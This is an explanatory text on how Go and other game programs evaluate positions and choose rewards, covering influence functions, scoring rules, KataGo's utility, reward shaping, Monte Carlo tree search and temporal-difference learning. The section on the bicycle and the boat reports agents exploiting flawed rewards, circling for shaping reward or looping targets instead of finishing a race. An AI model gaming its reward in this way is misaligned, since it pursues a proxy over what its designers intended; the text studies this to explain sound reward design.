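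### Influence and territory

Early in the game, most of the board is empty and few groups are settled, so a program must also estimate who is likely to control the open areas. The oldest method is an influence function, in which each stone gives the points around it a value, positive for black and negative for white, that shrinks with distance. Albert Zobrist based a program on this idea around 1970. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, it was the first Go program to beat a human, an absolute beginner.

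The results depend on how quickly influence fades, and programmers chose different rates. Go Intellect halved a stone's influence with each step, so at distance d it was 1/2^d, while Many Faces of Go used 1/d. Suppose an empty point is four steps away from each of three black stones and two steps from one white stone. With halving, its influence is 3/16 − 1/4 = −1/16, which slightly favours White. With 1/d, it is 3/4 − 1/2 = +1/4, which favours Black. The rules of Go don't determine which rate is right. A simple influence function also gives a dead stone as much influence as a living one, unless the program has worked out which stones are dead.

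Explorer tried to mark out territory more precisely. After it had estimated which groups were alive, weak or dead, it judged the board in four steps:

1. It looked for dividers, which are lines that the opponent probably can't cross, running between two stones of one colour or from a stone to the edge. It also marked potential dividers, which were less certain.
2. It used the dividers and stones to split the board into zones for each player. A well-enclosed zone counted as safe territory, a looser one as potential territory and a weaker one still as threatened. If a zone contained a strong enemy group, the program ignored it.
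3. It measured the distance from each point to the nearest black and white stones, up to five steps, without passing through enemy stones or dividers.
4. It used these distances to sort the points outside any territory into those near one player, those between the two and those far from both.

Each point of safe territory counted as +1 for Black or −1 for White. Points in potential territory and points near one player's stones got weights in between, and all others counted as zero. The program added up these values across the board and included the fixed bonus that White usually gets for moving second. Like Shannon's formula, this is a weighted sum, but a chess program can count rooks directly, whereas Explorer had to make a long series of judgements to count the points of each type.

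Müller found that a program that evaluates positions only by territory plays greedily, spreading its stones too thinly because each extension seems to add points. Suppose one move adds six points of territory, and another protects a twelve-point group from a threat the evaluation doesn't detect. The program already counts the group as alive, so the protective move gains nothing or appears to lose a point. The program takes the six points, the opponent kills the group, and the program loses 24 points.

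Only a very sophisticated evaluation would detect the small changes in a group's strength that make the second move worthwhile. Many programs therefore added bonuses or penalties for certain kinds of moves to the score for the position. Müller also wanted programs to maximize their chance of winning instead of their margin, which requires a different kind of estimate.

### What programs could prove

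Programs could prove that some groups were safe. In 1976, D. B. Benson published a mathematical test that identifies groups the opponent could never capture, even if the owner always passed. A group with two separate one-point eyes meets this test. The black group around four points in a row doesn't, because White could kill it with two consecutive moves inside it, although in a real game Black would answer the first. Explorer combined Benson's test with rules and small searches that recognized groups that are safe as long as the owner replies.

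Territory can be lost even when the stones around it are safe. Müller gives an example in which White can't capture the black stones around an area but can destroy the territory by forcing a standoff inside it, where neither side can capture the other.

Explorer could also work out the exact result of some races between two groups to capture each other, and the value of many small areas late in the game. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe treated the endgame as a sum of separate small games, and computers using their method could play one point better than professionals in some specially constructed positions.

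Another program, GoTools, solved problems about whether a group lives or dies at the level of a strong amateur, and it found an error in a published collection of such problems. But it worked only on completely enclosed groups with no more than 13 empty points. Groups in real games usually have gaps around them and neighbouring groups that may also be in danger. Bouzy and Cazenave considered programs' inability to handle these cases the main obstacle in computer Go. The exact methods worked best once walls had closed off parts of the board, by which time much of the game was already decided.

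### How well the programs played

Go players of different strengths even out their games by letting the weaker player start with several stones on the board. Between people, this handicap is usually nine stones at most. In 1998, the year after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the professional player Janice Kim gave the program Handtalk a handicap of more than twenty stones and still won. At that year's US Go Congress, Müller gave another program, Many Faces of Go, 29 stones and won. *Computer Go Survey* (Müller, 2000) lists the record of that game.

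These results make the programs look weaker than they were against ordinary opponents. Handtalk had earned a Japanese diploma for the rank of 3 kyu, a middling amateur level, by winning games against people. But as Bouzy and Cazenave point out, someone who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it easily. A hand-written evaluation repeats its mistakes in similar positions, so an opponent who finds a kind of group that the program misjudges can aim for it again in the next game.

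Over the following decade, programmers moved to Monte Carlo tree search, which judges positions by simulating games. Communications of the ACM explains that this method needs very little knowledge of Go. Programs became much stronger, but *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that they had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years when AlphaGo appeared.

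## Choosing what to reward: the result, the margin or steps on the way

The rules of Go determine who has won, but someone training a program to play still has to choose a reward. The program has to score the final board without help from the players. A win by forty points can count the same as a win by half a point, or count for more. The trainer can also reward the program before the game ends. Each of these choices affects how the program plays.

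### Scoring a board without anyone's agreement

Under Nihon Ki-in's *The Japanese Rules of Go* (1989), the official rules in Japan, a game stops when both players pass in succession. The players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them from the board. They use these stones, along with any they captured earlier, to fill in the opponent's territory. Whoever has more territory left wins. If one player asks to resume the game instead, the other must accept and has the right to play first.

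The Japanese rules define life and death. Stones are alive if the opponent can't capture them, or if capturing them would let their owner play a new stone that the opponent can't capture. Otherwise they are dead. But this definition depends on moves that nobody has played, so a program would need searches like Indigo's and Explorer's to apply it, and those searches made mistakes. The Nihon Ki-in supplies more than twenty worked examples of difficult shapes and asks players to apply the rules "in a spirit of good sense and mutual trust". If the players discover after passing that a move could still change the result, and so can't agree to end the game, they both lose.

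A program that learns from millions of games against itself can't have a person decide which stones are dead. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, reduce the game to ten rules that never mention life or death. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player scores one point for every stone of their colour on the board and one for every empty point that reaches only that colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path along the grid lines leads from it to a stone of that colour, crossing only empty points. A short program can check this by spreading out from each empty point until it meets stones.

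Suppose Black's living stones enclose twelve points, one of them occupied by a lone white stone that cannot survive. Two people using area scoring would give Black all twelve points. If both players pass under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the white stone scores one point for White. The eleven empty points reach both colours and score for nobody, so the area is worth −1 to Black instead of +12. To get the twelve points, Black has to capture the stone, which takes four moves if all four of its liberties are open.

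Black loses no points by making those moves, because a black stone in Black's own area scores the same as the empty space it fills. Under the Japanese rules, which count territory but not living stones, Black would lose a point with each of the four moves unless White replied inside the same area. *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* (2017), a Go forum post, gives this as the critical reason for training programs under area scoring, which all the major projects had done, as far as its author knew.

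The translation therefore replaced a judgement with extra moves. AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded AlphaGo and learned without human games, trained this way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that human scoring isn't well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. They trained the program under Tromp–Taylor scoring, with a limit of 722 moves per game, but scored its matches under Chinese rules. Chinese rules also count area, but let the players remove dead stones by agreement. The two methods give the same winner if the players capture every dead stone before passing; otherwise, a player who wins under Chinese rules can lose under Tromp–Taylor.

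Later programs brought the computer's rules closer to human practice. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program he trained under a modified version of the Tromp–Taylor rules. Under these rules, KataGo doesn't have to capture stones inside areas proved safe by a version of Benson's test. KataGo also has a computable approximation of the Japanese rules, which adds two phases of play after the players pass. In the second, a player gets a point of compensation for every move, so capturing dead stones doesn't lower the player's score.

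KataGo's approximation differs from the modern Japanese rules in a rare position known as "three points without capturing". It usually awards Black three points, as Japanese tradition did, whereas the modern rules treat the position as a standoff in which Black has to settle for two points to get anything. Even in Go, then, a formula for the result doesn't quite match what players mean by it, though the difference rarely matters.

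### A sure win by two points or a likely win by forty

The margin in a finished game of Go carries more information than the winner alone, but rewarding a program for every point can lead to the wrong move. Müller uses two positions to show why.

In both positions, Black can attack a white group at the top of the board, with a reasonable chance of killing it, or play a safe defensive move and let it live. If the attack fails, the white group survives inside Black's area and Black loses heavily. The positions differ only in the rest of the board. In one, Black has enough territory to win with the safe move, while in the other Black is behind and can win only by attacking.

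Müller gives no numbers, so suppose that in the first position the safe move is certain to win by 2 points, while the attack has a 70% chance of winning by 40 and a 30% chance of losing by 30. In the second position, Black has 12 fewer points elsewhere on the board.

| Position | Black's move | Final margin | Expected margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black ahead | Defend | +2 | +2 | 100% |
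| Black ahead | Attack | +40 or −30 | +19 | 70% |
| Black behind | Defend | −10 | −10 | 0% |
| Black behind | Attack | +28 or −42 | +7 | 70% |

A program that maximizes its expected margin attacks in both positions, because attacking is worth 17 points more than defending in each. In the first position, it gives up a certain win by attacking. A program that maximizes its chance of winning makes the right choice both times, defending in the first position and attacking in the second.

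Better estimates wouldn't help the first program. The missing 12 points lower the margin equally for both moves, so they don't affect which one it chooses. If the program scored the attack low enough to defend when ahead, it would also defend when behind, and lose for certain.

*Leela Zero Score* describes training a program to maximize the margin on a 9×9 board, to test a common belief among programmers that training on score differences doesn't work. The program did learn to play sensibly, but in games against a strong amateur it was prone to mistakes when the result was close. We would expect this, because a single point can decide a close game, and a program that maximizes the margin gives that point no more weight than any other. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one program on a small board.

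### Slack moves

AlphaGo learned only from who won, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by fifty. When it was ahead, it often played what Go players call slack moves, which gain fewer points than other available moves. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, by half a point in the first game of their match, although commentators thought it had been comfortably ahead.

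Suppose a program leads by 8 points. One move gains 3 more points but leaves a weakness that gives the opponent a 0.5% chance of turning the game around. Another gains nothing but removes the weakness, which lowers that chance to 0.1%. The program plays the second move because it wins 99.9% of the time rather than 99.5%. This makes its win safer, though a human may think it has wasted 3 points.

Not all slack moves are safer, though. If two moves are both certain to win, they have equal value for a program rewarded only for winning, even if one wins by more. Small errors in the program's estimates may then decide which move it plays. The same happens when every move loses. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, call this a known deficiency of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. Once the result is apparent, these programs have little incentive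 to extend a lead or to catch up.

This matters most in handicap games, where the stronger player needs to close the gap gradually. Programmers used a method called dynamic komi to give the program something to play for. Komi is White's bonus for moving second. While choosing its moves, the program uses a different komi that makes the game look closer than it is. One version sets it to

new komi = k + α × (Black's expected margin),

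where k is the real komi and α is usually between 0 and 1. Suppose White has given a handicap, the real komi is 0.5, and White's program expects to lose by 15. With α = 0.6, it searches as if the komi were 0.5 + 0.6 × 15 = 9.5, and now seems to be only 6 points behind. Moves that recover a few points will noticeably improve its estimated chance of winning. Programmers lower α towards the end of the game, when the estimates are more reliable and only the real komi matters.

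Wu and colleagues built their own version, with a network that estimates the chance of winning for 41 values of komi. The table shows how often their program won while giving a baseline program a handicap.

| Handicap | Without dynamic komi | With dynamic komi |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

The program won more real games when it aimed to win under a changed komi. This couldn't happen if its estimates were perfect, but an imperfect program can't reliably distinguish a 2% chance of winning from a 3% chance, and changing the komi makes the differences between moves larger.

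A network can also misjudge positions when it plays with a different komi from the one it was trained on. AlphaGo's networks learned from games with a komi of 7.5, while some Go servers use 6.5. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 but loses with 7.5, so a network trained at 7.5 will judge that position wrongly in a game played at 6.5. Wu and colleagues say that this rarely decides a game, but that it contributed to the program DeepZenGo's loss to the professional Mi Yuting at the World Go Championship. One of the program's developers suggested using a komi of 5.5 in its playouts (fast simulated games). Combined with the network's estimates at 7.5, this would make the program behave roughly as if the komi were 6.5.

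### How KataGo counts both

KataGo's objective includes the margin as well as the win. If x is its final margin in points, the program tries to maximize the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the program expects when it starts its search. The constant c sets how much the margin counts. David Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

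The arctan curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so the margin term stays between −c and +c. With c = 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so a loss is never worth more than a win, whatever the margin.

In the position where Black is ahead, with b = 19, c = 0.4 and x₀ = 2, the safe win by 2 is worth 1.00, which is 1 for the win and 0 for the margin. The attack is worth about 0.52, which is 0.4 for its 70% chance of winning (0.7 − 0.3) and about 0.12 for its margins. KataGo would defend, as would a program that counts only wins.

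Suppose KataGo can choose between a certain win by 2 and a certain win by 12. The second is worth 1.12, so KataGo takes the extra 10 points, whereas AlphaGo would have valued both wins equally. Because x₀ moves with the expected margin, KataGo has a similar incentive to add points when it is already 30 ahead.

Rewarding the margin makes KataGo's play slightly less safe. If the larger win carried some risk of losing by 2 points instead, KataGo would accept that risk as long as its chance of winning stayed above about 94%. A player who cares only about winning would never take that risk. Wu accepted it to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. Someone studying a game usually wants to know which move is worth more points, even after the winner is clear.

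KataGo plays its training games to the end because it can still learn about the margin after the winner is clear. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned most games once they were clearly lost.

### Paying for captures

Learning from the result alone is slow. Reward shaping tries to speed it up by adding rewards along the way. In chess, the obvious choice is to reward material.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto say in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that a chess program should earn a reward only for winning. They warn that a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game.

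Suppose a program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and the usual piece values for its captures. It earns 9 − 1 = 8 if it takes the queen and then loses, but only 1 if it wins without capturing anything. Between these two outcomes, a program that maximizes this reward will take the queen and lose, and more training will make it better at doing so.

Smaller rewards reduce the problem. At 0.01 per point of material, capturing all 39 points of the opponent's original pieces adds only 0.39, which can't make up for the difference of 2 between losing and winning. But a program that could checkmate now would still earn more by capturing the remaining pieces first, as long as the win didn't become much less likely.

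AlphaGo Zero got no reward for capturing stones, but after three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing them, much as human beginners do, Silver and colleagues write. By 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. Because only the result was rewarded, the program could give up the habit when it stopped winning games, whereas a reward for every captured stone would have kept reinforcing it.

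### When extra rewards are safe

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add rewards without this danger, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The programmer chooses a function Φ that gives every position a number, called its potential. When the program goes from position s to position s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. In games that are sure to end, γ can be 1, so every reward counts in full. The theorem is that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function the programmer chooses for Φ.

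The proof is easiest to follow by adding up the extra rewards over a game that passes through the positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s_T is the finished position:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is 0 in every finished position, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The program can't affect this number, since it depends only on the starting position. All ways of playing gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

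With material as Φ and γ = 1, the program gains 9 when it captures a queen and loses 5 when the opponent takes one of its rooks. If both happen and the program is then checkmated, its potential just before the end is +4.

| Event | Φ afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start of the game | 0 | none |
| Program captures a queen | +9 | +9 |
| Opponent captures a rook | +4 | −5 |
| Opponent gives checkmate | 0 | −4 |

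The extra rewards add up to 0, so the program's total reward is the −1 for the result. A win without any captures earns +1, as it should.

The last row matters because if the programmer left Φ at +4 after checkmate, the program would keep those 4 points and receive 4 − 1 = 3 for losing, more than for the win without captures. Setting the potential of finished positions to 0 removes whatever points the program still has from Φ, whether it has won or lost.

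Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. So a programmer who doesn't know in advance how a task works can be sure an extra reward won't change the best policy only if the reward comes from a potential.

But even when the reward makes the right policy the best one, a program can take very long to find it. How much F helps depends on Φ. The ideal potential would be the value under perfect play, v\*. If the opponent made no mistakes, a perfect move would then bring a total reward of 0, and a move that turned a won game into a lost one would immediately lose 2 points. The program could learn from each mistake without waiting for the end of the game.

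In chess, material is a rough substitute for v\*, but the theorem doesn't provide one for Go. A programmer could use the difference in captured stones as Φ without changing the best policy. But a program that gave up five stones for a whole side of the board would lose 5 points of reward at once, and might not get them back until the end of the game, perhaps two hundred moves later. During training, the extra reward would therefore often discourage good moves. A useful Φ for Go requires a good estimate of who is winning, which is what was missing in the first place. KataGo gets more detailed feedback without changing the reward, by also learning to predict who will own each point of the board.

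### The bicycle and the boat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an extra reward that went wrong outside board games. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. Because a beginner would almost never reach the goal by chance, they also rewarded the program for riding towards it. They didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

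On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. The program received a reward for the first half and no penalty for the second, so every lap increased its total reward. Circling is also a stable way to ride a bicycle. With a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, and γ = 1, the rewards from the two halves would have summed to zero.

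In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a similar failure in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Their program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course. Clark and Amodei used these points as the reward because they expected a program that scored well to finish the race too. But the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

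Adding a potential to the reward wouldn't have been enough to fix the boat race, because the reward was based entirely on points and gave nothing for finishing. A programmer could have written the real objective, finishing the race, in one line, since the game detects when a boat crosses the finish line.

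## Estimating value from finished games: playouts and temporal differences

Before deep neural networks, programmers had two ways to judge unfinished positions using only game outcomes, without a formula from experts. A program could finish the game many times from the current position and average the results, or it could learn an evaluation function in advance from games it had already played. Averaging made Go programs strong on small boards, while learning produced a world-class backgammon program in the early 1990s but only weak Go programs.

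### Playing to the end at random

In a playout, the program picks moves for both sides by a quick rule, perhaps at random, until the game is over, and then scores the final board. If it wins W of N playouts, it estimates its chance of winning as W/N. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) traces the use of such simulations in games back to work in 1973 on blackjack, where the cards are already random. In 1990, Bruce Abramson considered using them for games without chance, with the program adding the randomness.

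Playouts suit Go because each one follows a single line of play, so it can reach a board where every point is settled and a simple count gives the right score. A group with two eyes survives every playout, as long as the players don't fill their own eyes, while a group that still needs its second eye survives some playouts and dies in others. The average therefore reflects life and death, even though the program has no definition of a group.

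In *Monte Carlo Go*, Brügmann (1993) tried this on a 9×9 board with a program called Gobble. Beyond the rules of Go, Gobble had little built in except a rule against filling an eye that a group needed to live. After each playout, it credited the final score to every point where Black had been the first to play, whether on move 5 or move 50. One playout therefore gave evidence about dozens of moves, but the method discarded information about when each move was good. In later playouts, Gobble played the moves with the best average scores earlier, and swapped some of them at random to avoid settling on one order too soon.

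After 10,000 playouts from the empty board, Gobble valued Black's moves at between 0.9 and 5.3 points, with the highest values near the centre. Human players also prefer the centre on a board this small. The four corners should have been equal by symmetry, but their values ranged from 0.9 to 2.1, so the averages still contained a lot of random error.

Brügmann estimated Gobble's strength at about 25 kyu, a little better than a human who has played a few games. He based this on twenty games against Many Faces of Go, in which Gobble needed a handicap of two or three stones. Coulom writes in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that the program was "not taken seriously" at the time.

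### What more playouts can't correct

The chance error in W/N has a simple formula. If the true chance of winning a playout is p, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

When the chances of winning are even, the standard error is 0.05 for 100 playouts and 0.005 for 10,000, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many playouts. (On the scale from −1 to 1, both errors double.) Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, also says that about 10,000 playouts are needed for a precision of 0.01. Choosing an opening move on a 9×9 board this way would take 810,000 playouts, 10,000 for each of the 81 possible moves.

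More playouts bring W/N closer to p, but p is the chance of winning when both players choose their moves by the playout rule. If the rule produces bad moves, p can be far from the value under good play, and averaging more playouts does not reduce this bias.

Suppose Black threatens to capture a large group, and only one of White's 40 legal replies saves it. If White finds that reply, Black has wasted a move and loses the game; otherwise Black wins. A competent opponent would find it, but if White replies at random in the playouts, Black wins about 97.5% of them. With 10,000 playouts, the standard error is less than 0.002, so the program gets a very precise estimate that is far too high.

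Gobble made this mistake in the game that Brügmann analyses in detail. It kept making threats that its opponent could easily answer, and it lost territory in a corner through one of them. Brügmann thought the points Gobble would gain if the opponent overlooked the threat must have outweighed the loss in its evaluation.

Better moves in the playouts can help, but not if the program always picks the same move in a given position. Gelly and colleagues consider a rule of this kind that picks the best move in 90% of positions. It produces only one game from any starting position, and if that game contains one of the mistakes, repeating it a thousand times gives the same wrong answer. Some randomness spreads the playouts over different continuations. The results then also differ between a position where most sensible moves win and one where only a single difficult sequence does, which is useful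 against an opponent who also makes mistakes.

### Joining playouts to a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search reduces the bias by using the results of earlier playouts to choose moves in later ones. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the number of playouts and wins for each, and repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, it follows the stored tree, usually choosing the move with the best record for the player whose turn it is.
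2. When it leaves the stored tree, it finishes the game with quick random moves.
3. It adds the result to the record of every stored position it went through.
4. It adds the first new position to the tree.

In the example with 40 replies, Black keeps losing the playouts that start with White's correct reply, so the program chooses that reply for White more and more often. If 9,000 of 10,000 playouts start with it, and Black wins only the other 1,000, Black's winning rate drops from 97.5% to 10%. The quick random moves at the end of each playout are as weak as before, but they now start one move later.

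The program can't simply follow the best record every time, because a good move may have lost its first few playouts by bad luck. UCT, a version of the method that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, gives a bonus to moves it has tried less often. It picks the move with the highest

W_i/N_i + c√(ln t / N_i).

W_i and N_i are the wins and playouts for move i, t is the total number of playouts, and c sets the size of the bonus. Coulom's slides on Crazy Stone show three moves with records of 4 wins out of 9, 2 out of 6 and 14 out of 15. With c = 1, they score about 1.06, 1.09 and 1.41, so the third move gets the next playout. The second move has the worst record but scores higher than the first because the program has tried it least. If the third move keeps winning at the same rate, the program will try the second again after about 50 more playouts.

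Given enough time, UCT finds the best move. At every position in the tree, almost all the playouts eventually go to the best reply, so the average result approaches the value under perfect play. However, this is guaranteed only in the limit, and a program has to move long before the averages converge.

Rémi Coulom had met this difficulty in his program Crazy Stone, which he describes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). Averaging all the playouts from a position underestimates its value, because some of them begin with bad moves. Using only the average of the best-scoring move overestimates it. Suppose 50 moves all have a true winning chance of 0.50 and get 100 playouts each. The highest of the 50 averages will be about 0.61 by chance alone, so the program will overrate that move.

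Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from 9×9 games. He also tested a mixture that starts close to the average and relies more on the best moves as playouts accumulate. The table gives the average error of each estimate in points.

| Playouts | Average of all playouts | Highest value among the moves | Coulom's mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 |
| 2,048 | −3.15 | +5.37 | +0.77 |
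| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 |

The comparison favours the mixture, because Coulom tuned it on the same kind of data and treated its own estimate after twice as many playouts as the correct answer. But this bias is far too small to explain the difference between the other two columns.

Crazy Stone won 61% of 100 games against a version of Indigo that also used playouts. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25% with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16, while GNU Go used about 22 seconds. It lost mostly because of long forced sequences that GNU Go could easily read, and won by judging the whole board better. It won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 2006 Computer Olympiad.

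Coulom doubted that searching the whole board this way would be reasonable on 19×19. A year later, MoGo won the 19×19 Olympiad tournament with Monte Carlo tree search. After a 2009 event, Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues judged in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* that programs were very close to the best humans on 9×9. In 2012, Gelly and colleagues reported professional strength on 9×9 and strong amateur strength on 19×19.

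### The final result or the next estimate

A playout estimate is of little use once the program moves to a different position. A learned evaluation function is trained in advance, so evaluating a new position takes only one calculation.

Let V(s) be the program's current estimate of Black's chance of winning from position s. After a game, the program can move V(s) a little towards the outcome z, which is 1 if Black won and 0 otherwise:

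new V(s) = V(s) + α(z − V(s)).

The step size α is a small number such as 0.1. Applying this update to every position in every game amounts to regression on the final result.

Temporal-difference learning replaces z with the program's own estimate for the next position, s′. The simplest version, TD(0), is

new V(s) = V(s) + α(V(s′) − V(s)).

If the estimate is 0.50, the next one is 0.70 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. The program can make this change before the game ends. The last position has no next estimate, so the program uses the game's outcome, z, as the target there.

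A program can't keep a separate entry for every position in Go or chess, so it computes V(s) from a set of adjustable weights, w. It then has to change the weights instead of the estimate itself. The general method, TD(λ), changes them after each move by

Δw = α(V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t))e_t, where e_t = ∇V(s_t) + λe_(t−1).

Here ∇V(s_t) lists how much the estimate for position s_t would change if each weight rose slightly. e_t adds up these lists over the game so far, multiplying the older ones by λ at every move. With λ = 0, only the current position counts, which gives TD(0). With λ = 1, earlier positions count in full, and the weight changes add up to the same total as regression on the final result if the program waits until the game ends to apply them.

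### Blaming a blunder

The choice of λ determines which positions lose value after a mistake. Suppose Black gradually builds an advantage, blunders and loses. For simplicity, each position's estimate is stored separately and α is 0.1. The last three columns show how much each estimate changes.

| Position | Estimate | TD(0) | TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | Final result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.010 | +0.003 | −0.050 |
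| 2 | 0.60 | +0.010 | −0.015 | −0.060 |
| 3, just before the blunder | 0.70 | −0.040 | −0.050 | −0.070 |
| 4, just after the blunder | 0.30 | −0.010 | −0.020 | −0.030 |
| 5, the last before the end | 0.20 | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

Regression on the final result lowers all five estimates, including those for the first two positions, where Black had done nothing wrong. TD(0) raises those two slightly and most reduces the estimate for position 3, just before the blunder. Position 3 was good and the mistake was the move Black chose there, but lowering its estimate makes sense because V estimates Black's chances given how Black actually plays, and Black sometimes blunders in this position. To avoid the blunder next time, the program relies on the low estimate for position 4.

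TD(0) could find the blunder only because the estimates were already reasonable. If all five had been 0.50, TD(0) would have changed only the last one, to 0.45. If the same game were played again, the estimate for position 4 would drop only from 0.50 to 0.495. When each position has its own entry, a 60-move game would have to be played 60 times before its result changed the estimate for the first position. Regression on the final result changes that estimate after one game. Shared weights speed up TD(0) because a change for one position also affects similar positions.

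The two methods therefore have opposite weaknesses. The final result is an unbiased sample of the position's value given how the players play, but it varies a lot because it depends on everything that happens later. Its standard deviation is 0.5 at even chances. The next estimate usually varies much less, so the program needs fewer games to average out the noise, but any error in that estimate becomes part of the target. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce some of this bias in exchange for more variance.

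### Why Samuel fixed one term

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning from later estimates in the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program scored positions with a weighted sum of terms, as Shannon had proposed for chess. After each pair of moves, it compared its earlier score with a new one found by searching ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the program gave more weight to terms that had favoured it in the earlier position, and less to those that had counted against it.

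Samuel's checkers program chose 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and learned their weights, but Samuel didn't let it change the term for its lead in pieces. He said this term was in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If the term's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and more training would have made it better at that game.

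A footnote gives another reason for fixing the piece term. Samuel's learning rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, and a program can get perfect agreement from a score unrelated to the game. If it counts the squares on the board, for example, the score is always 64, the difference is always zero, and the rule has nothing to correct. The fixed piece term prevented this because it made the score change whenever a player captured a piece.

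Samuel's checkers program never used the result of the game to adjust its weights, so it learned mainly to predict its lead in pieces. This was a reasonable substitute in checkers, where most games end with one side losing all its pieces. Later programs correct their estimates using the outcome. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a constant estimate of 0.50 stays consistent throughout the game but is wrong by 0.50 when one side wins.

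Samuel did use the game's result to choose between two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would try different weights.

After 28 games, people who played the program described it as a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. One fault was that it credited positions just before a spectacular gain instead of the earlier ones that had made the gain possible. To correct this, Samuel had the program compare positions further apart until the score difference was large enough to matter. He admitted that this could credit a position too far back. In a second series of games, learning was more stable, and Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of its first 28 games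 against Beta.

The program never reached master strength. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports great improvement but says it still couldn't outplay checkers masters. In a harsher draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that the program had to credit or blame all its terms more or less indiscriminately, and that it improved mainly because computers were fast. Its reputation exceeded its actual strength. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, many people thought checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

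### Backgammon, and the same method in Go

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to judge positions in backgammon, a dice game in which players race their pieces around a board. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski describe the program in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods*. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from selected features of the position. Tesauro trained the network by TD(0), using only games that the program played against itself. With a search of two moves ahead, TD-Gammon could compete with the best human players.

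Schraudolph and his colleagues first tried much the same method on 9×9 Go. Their network had an input for each point of the board, 40 hidden units and one output, which predicted the difference in score. After 659,000 games against itself, it barely beat Wally, a weak public-domain program.

The dice explain part of the difference. They lead a program that plays against itself into many different positions, whereas a Go program that always plays the move it rates highest may repeat the same game. The Go researchers had to add randomness to the choice of moves, starting with fully random play and gradually making it less random. The number of possible moves doesn't explain the difference, since looking more than a few moves ahead is impractical in backgammon too.

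Dice also make long plans less reliable, so a player gains less from reading far ahead. They make values smoother too. Moving one piece by one space usually changes the chance of winning only a little, because many different rolls can follow. In Go, which has no dice, one extra liberty can decide whether a large group lives. A network with a few dozen units can approximate a smooth function much more easily than a function with jumps like these.

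But Go was only part of the reason for the slow learning. The first network treated the 81 points as unrelated inputs, so a pattern it learned in one corner didn't help it in another. It also learned from a single number, although a finished Go board shows who owns each point.

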